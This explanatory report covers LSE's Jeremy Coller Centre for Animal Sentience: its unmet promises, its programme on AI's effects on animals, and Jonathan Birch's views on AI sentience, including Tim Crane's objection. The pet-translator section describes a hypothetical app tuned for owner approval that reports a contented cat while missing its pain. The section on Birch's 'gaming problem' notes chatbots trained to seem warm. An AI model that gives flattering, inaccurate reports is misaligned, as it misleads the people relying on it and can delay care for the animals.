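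McCulloch's articles are advocacy by a qualified researcher. They apply existing evidence to a political question and report no new data. The centre has not yet published a full analysis of how veterinary associations reach their positions, which would test the claim that industry ties shape those positions.

### Commissioned work and the promises of March 2025

The centre's staff also do paid work for outside clients through LSE Consulting, the university's consulting arm. LSE Consulting helped Birch prepare the winning bid for the 2021 review and administers such contracts. The current commissions concern insect sentience, but LSE does not name the clients or say whether the forthcoming insect report is one of these projects.

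In LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026), Birch links earlier work to the UK government's plan to ban boiling lobsters alive and to California's ban on octopus farming. Birch bases the lobster claim on the 2021 review, so the credit belongs to the review team rather than the centre. California passed its ban in 2024, before the centre existed. Birch also says the government is very likely to ban gassing pigs with carbon dioxide, a practice McCulloch had criticised for years, but does not claim the centre brought this about.

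By December 2026, the centre had published none of the guidance that LSE promised policymakers at the founding and hoped charities would use in their daily work. The cultivated meat study comes closest, since a charity or company could use it to choose a message, but it covers one product and the effects were small.

Much of the rest is public communication. LSE's *News and commentary* lists six posts on LSE blogs, along with interviews, a podcast and a video on pig farming. It also lists a scholarly contribution, a substantial update to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on animal consciousness. The centre's first conference is due on 17 and 18 May 2027. Fourteen months is a short time to finish a book or change how charities work, and the centre is funded until 2036, so the missing guidance is more a reason to check again in a year or two than a sign of failure.

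## What the centre does on AI, and whether it studies AI sentience

The centre's AI programme is about how AI systems affect animals. A camera system in a pig shed, for example, is relevant because the pigs can suffer. Whether an AI system could itself have feelings is a separate question. Birch, who directs the centre, has also written a good deal about AI sentience, so people easily assume that the centre researches it.

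### What AI does to animals

The programme aims to "ensure the AI sector respects all sentient beings", according to LSE's *Animals and AI*. Birch leads it, and Natasha Boyland is its research officer. Most of its cases come from Birch's founding statement of March 2025.

One is the automated farm. Birch wrote in the statement, which LSE published, that technology companies are funding start-ups that use AI systems instead of people to check animals for health and welfare problems. Software can watch every animal all day, which no farmworker can, and it may spot a limp early. But the farm's owner decides what counts as a problem. A lame cow gives less milk, so treating her serves both profit and welfare. A sow that chews the bars of her crate for hours may still gain weight normally, so an owner concerned only with output has no reason to have the system flag her. Good monitoring could even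 let farms keep more animals crowded together, because they would catch disease sooner.

Researchers outside the centre share this worry. Dawkins (2025), in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warns that welfare could become subordinate to the drive for efficiency. Dawkins's conditions for the technology include acceptance by both the public and the industry that its automated measures capture good welfare, and scientific evidence of real improvement. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a camera can count steps and coughs but cannot directly measure boredom or fear.

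A sensible rule for driverless cars would not require them always to brake for animals, because braking hard for a fox may spare the fox but injure the people in the car behind. A car could still slow down at dusk on roads where deer cross, or swerve slightly when the next lane is empty. Existing law offers little guidance, because British drivers must stop after hitting a dog, a horse or a cow, but not after hitting a cat, a fox or a bird. If a manufacturer counts only the collisions it must legally report, its engineers will have no data on collisions with hedgehogs and no reason to make its cars avoid them.

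In Birch's third case, a user asks a chatbot for help in exploiting or abusing animals. A request for help running a dogfight is easy to refuse, but it is harder to respond to requests about practices that are cruel and yet legal, or at least normal. For example, a chatbot asked for a lobster recipe could tell the cook to drop the animal alive into boiling water, suggest stunning it first, or decline. Each response implies a position on the evidence about decapods, and the chatbot will repeat it to a very large number of cooks.

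A week before the centre opened, Birch, Isabella Logothetis and Spencer Jury published a blog article on AI "smart collars" for cats and dogs, which are already on sale. LSE's *New blog article* (2025) describes it as discussing what it means to hand over the punishment of pets to an AI system, with recommendations for owners and others. A person punishing a dog can stop when they see it cower, but an owner using a collar may be in another room or at work when the software misreads a bark.

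### How a pet translator could mislead its owner

LSE's *How AI is helping* (2025), the advertisement for the centre's launch panel, included the question of whether people would trust a device that claimed to translate their pet's emotions into English. There is a good reason to hesitate even if nobody intends to deceive.

A developer might train such an app on recordings of cats that people have labelled "content", "hungry" or "in pain". The cat cannot correct the labels, so the app learns to reproduce people's guesses. A language model then turns each label into a sentence in the cat's supposed voice. The developer then adjusts the app to improve its reviews and keep its subscribers. Owners would rather read that their cat missed them than that it hurts, particularly if the vet then finds nothing wrong, so each round of adjustment favours cheerful translations.

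Ordinary accuracy figures may not show this. Suppose a cat is in pain on 10 days out of 100. A careful app detects the pain on 8 of those days and raises 9 false alarms on the other 90, so it is right on 89 days. An app that reports a contented cat every day would please the owner more and be right on 90 days, despite missing all the pain.

An app that misses a cat's pain can leave the cat worse off than no app at all, because its owner may delay calling a vet. Arthritic cats tend to sleep more and jump less, which is easy to put down to age. An owner with no app might be unsure and call a vet, but one whose app rates the cat as relaxed every evening may wait months. A developer could guard against this by testing the app against veterinary examinations, checking whether the flagged behaviour fades after pain relief, and publishing the share of painful days the app misses.

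Birch's founding statement does, however, list decoding animal communication among the good uses of AI that governments should support. The launch panel included Jane Lawton of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI for that purpose. A research team has more reason than a company selling reassurance to publish its errors and let other scientists check them against what the animals do next.

The other panellists were Birch and the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Leonie Bossert and Jeff Sebo. The advertised topics were all about AI's effects on animals, and also included farms with no humans and cars that do not take account of birds and foxes.

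### The projects, and the missing code of practice

LSE lists three current projects: a "major independent report" on the AI sector, a study of aquaculture, and an assessment of how AI could help monitor slaughterhouses. It gives no publication dates.

The slaughterhouse project may have the quickest practical use. England has required cameras in slaughterhouses since 2018, but inspectors cannot watch all the footage. Software could find footage of an animal that seems to regain consciousness after stunning, or of a worker hitting one, and send it to a vet. Whether that helps depends on who receives the alerts, because the company that runs the slaughterhouse can ignore them if they go only to it.

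The difficulty on fish farms is different because one cage may hold tens of thousands of animals and nobody inspects them one by one. Cameras that track swimming and feeding could let farms monitor these fish individually for the first time, but farms could also use them only to cut feed costs.

The programme's most recent publication is "AI in farming must put animal welfare first", a 2026 post by members of the Animals and AI team on LSE's European politics blog. According to LSE, the post warns that farms may put production goals ahead of welfare and calls for welfare to be at the centre of the technology. Dawkins had already taken a similar position. Team members have also spoken about AI to people who work with farm animals. LSE records that Birch joined a panel on AI on farms at the London Vet Show in 2025, and that Boyland spoke on AI and farmed animals at the Oxford Real Farming Conference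 in 2026.

When LSE announced the centre in March 2025, it promised a code of practice for the AI industry. The code had not appeared by December 2026, and LSE does not list one among the centre's outputs or current projects. In his own statement on the day of the announcement, Birch mentioned "world-leading codes of practice" for insect farming but no code for the AI industry.

LSE may intend the sector report to come first, which would be reasonable, since a code needs an account of what companies currently do. But the code was the most concrete thing LSE offered on AI, and LSE has set no date for it. Meanwhile, companies are deciding for themselves on matters the code would cover, such as what a chatbot should refuse.

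### Whether the centre researches AI sentience

None of the centre's four priority areas covers AI sentience. The centre will hold its first conference at Senate House in London in May 2027. In the call for abstracts, it tells applicants that it does not want talks "purely about the possibility of sentience in AI", or about sentience in anything else that is not an animal. Every talk must have a substantial connection to animal sentience.

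The same call encourages other kinds of work on AI. If two abstracts are equally good, the organisers will prefer the one with a substantial AI connection, such as a study that uses AI to understand animal minds or research on how governments should regulate AI's effects on other species. The word "purely" also leaves some room, so a talk on whether tests for pain in crabs would work on a chatbot would presumably qualify if the crabs were a real part of it.

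The centre does host discussion of AI minds. David DeGrazia's public lecture on 23 November 2026 was about moral status, meaning which beings matter morally for their own sake and why. LSE's *Investigating moral status* advertised it as covering animal ethics, brain organoids (small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and AI. However, a lecture by a visiting speaker does not show that the centre itself researches AI sentience.

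Coller's interest in AI is even weaker evidence that the centre studies AI sentience. At the opening and through the Coller Dolittle Prize, he has expressed the hope that people can use AI to understand what sentient animals communicate.

Some of LSE's activity on AI sentience happens outside the centre. In June 2025 Birch spoke at a workshop on whether machines could be conscious and whether they would then deserve moral consideration. The Department of Government ran the workshop with money from an LSE research fund, according to LSE's *Artificial Consciousness & The Morality of Machines* (2025).

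### What Birch thinks about AI sentience

Birch does not think a chatbot's statements about its feelings are good evidence that it has any. In *The Edge of Sentience* he calls this the gaming problem. When an injured animal seeks out a painkiller, that counts as evidence of pain partly because the animal has not studied how humans behave in pain and has nothing to gain from copying them. A large language model, the system behind a chatbot, learns from a vast amount of human writing, including many descriptions of pain, so it can produce the right words whether or not it feels anything. Companies may also train it to seem warm because users like that.

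The problem also affects more sophisticated tests. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Birch and other researchers had language models play a game in which the highest-scoring choice sometimes came with a stated amount of pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. A trade-off like this would count as evidence of sentience in a bee, but in a language model it may only reflect the many human texts in which people avoid severe pain. The researchers did not claim that the models felt anything.

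A chatbot's words are poor evidence of whether it feels anything. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, a 2025 preprint, Birch distinguishes the character from the system that produces it. He argues that the friendly companion in a chat window is a role, with no continuing person behind it from one message to the next, but that something in the underlying computation might still be conscious, in a form very unlike a human's. He thinks the science of consciousness is too immature to settle the question, so society must avoid both mistaking the character for a real person and dismissing the possibility of a stranger kind of mind.

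The book gives a similar warning against complacency. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blogger's summary of that part of the book, Birch argues that a lack of evidence for sentience in AI doesn't show that it is absent, and that sentience is even harder to judge in AI than in little-studied animals. He fears that developers could create sentient AI, and suffering on a huge scale, long before anyone recognised it.

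One way round the gaming problem is to examine how a system works instead of what it says. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a 2025 article by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Birch and many others (listed on LSE Research Online), does this by working out what each scientific theory of consciousness would require of a machine. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when a brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so an investigator would look for a similar broadcast in the AI's design. This method is harder to game than a test based on conversation, but its results are only as reliable as the theories, and Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would give none of them more than a 50% chance of being correct.

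In the book, Birch recommends that regulation "run ahead" of the technology as a precaution. Lawmakers should plan for the systems that developers could plausibly build next, because waiting for proof would mean acting after the harm had begun. Possible measures range from a pause on research that might create sentient AI to a milder licensing scheme that requires developers to be open about their work. As with animals, Birch wants citizens' panels to judge which measures are proportionate.

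Birch also expects political debate about AI sentience to begin before the science is settled. Many people now form social relationships with AI systems, and calls to give those systems legal protection may not be far off, according to the summary of *What if AI becomes conscious?* (Birch, 2025), an interview on an LSE blog.

### An objection from Tim Crane

The journal *Animal Sentience* had published 21 commentaries on Birch's summary of the book by December 2026, and five have AI or artificial sentience in their titles. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) shares Birch's doubts about today's language models but rejects all three of his reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously.

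Crane mainly objects to computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. Crane writes that using this view to argue that a computer might be sentient is "straightforwardly question-begging", because the two sides disagree about whether computation is enough. Crane also accuses Birch of blurring the difference between a simulation and a replica. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a computer model of a worm's brain may likewise contain no feeling. On this view, some other kind of artificial mind may be possible even if today's sort of AI never becomes one.

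Birch had not replied in the journal by 1 December 2026, but his earlier work contains an answer. His approach requires only a realistic possibility of sentience, so he does not need functionalism to be true. He told 80,000 Hours that it is unreasonable to be so sure of one theory that you stop taking the alternatives seriously.

This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't settle the argument. Birch says a possibility needs some positive evidence before anyone acts on it. His example of an unreasonable person is someone who warns that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain, but only on Tuesdays. Crane could ask what evidence makes sentience through computation more credible than the soap claim. A fair answer is that functionalism has serious arguments behind it and many scientists use it as a working assumption. But those arguments are mostly philosophical, whereas the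 case for protecting crabs rests on experiments with crabs. The arguments for functionalism seem strong enough to justify research and openness from developers, but not a ban.

### Which of these works carry the centre's name

Very little of Birch's work on AI sentience is linked to the centre. *The Edge of Sentience* came out in August 2024, seven months before LSE announced the centre. The preprint and the article on indicators are from 2025, but neither is in the centre's list of news and commentary. The list also omits the interview on conscious AI, although it includes the posts on dog collars and farming from the same family of LSE blogs. The only listed item directly linked to Birch's work on AI sentience is the 2025 Nayef Al-Rodhan Book Prize, which he won for *The Edge of Sentience*, a book mostly about humans and other animals.

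However, a video from the magazine Aeon, which QOSHE's *Is AI already conscious?* (2026) reposted, introduces Birch as the centre's director and presents his case against dismissing AI consciousness. A viewer could reasonably take his argument for the centre's research.
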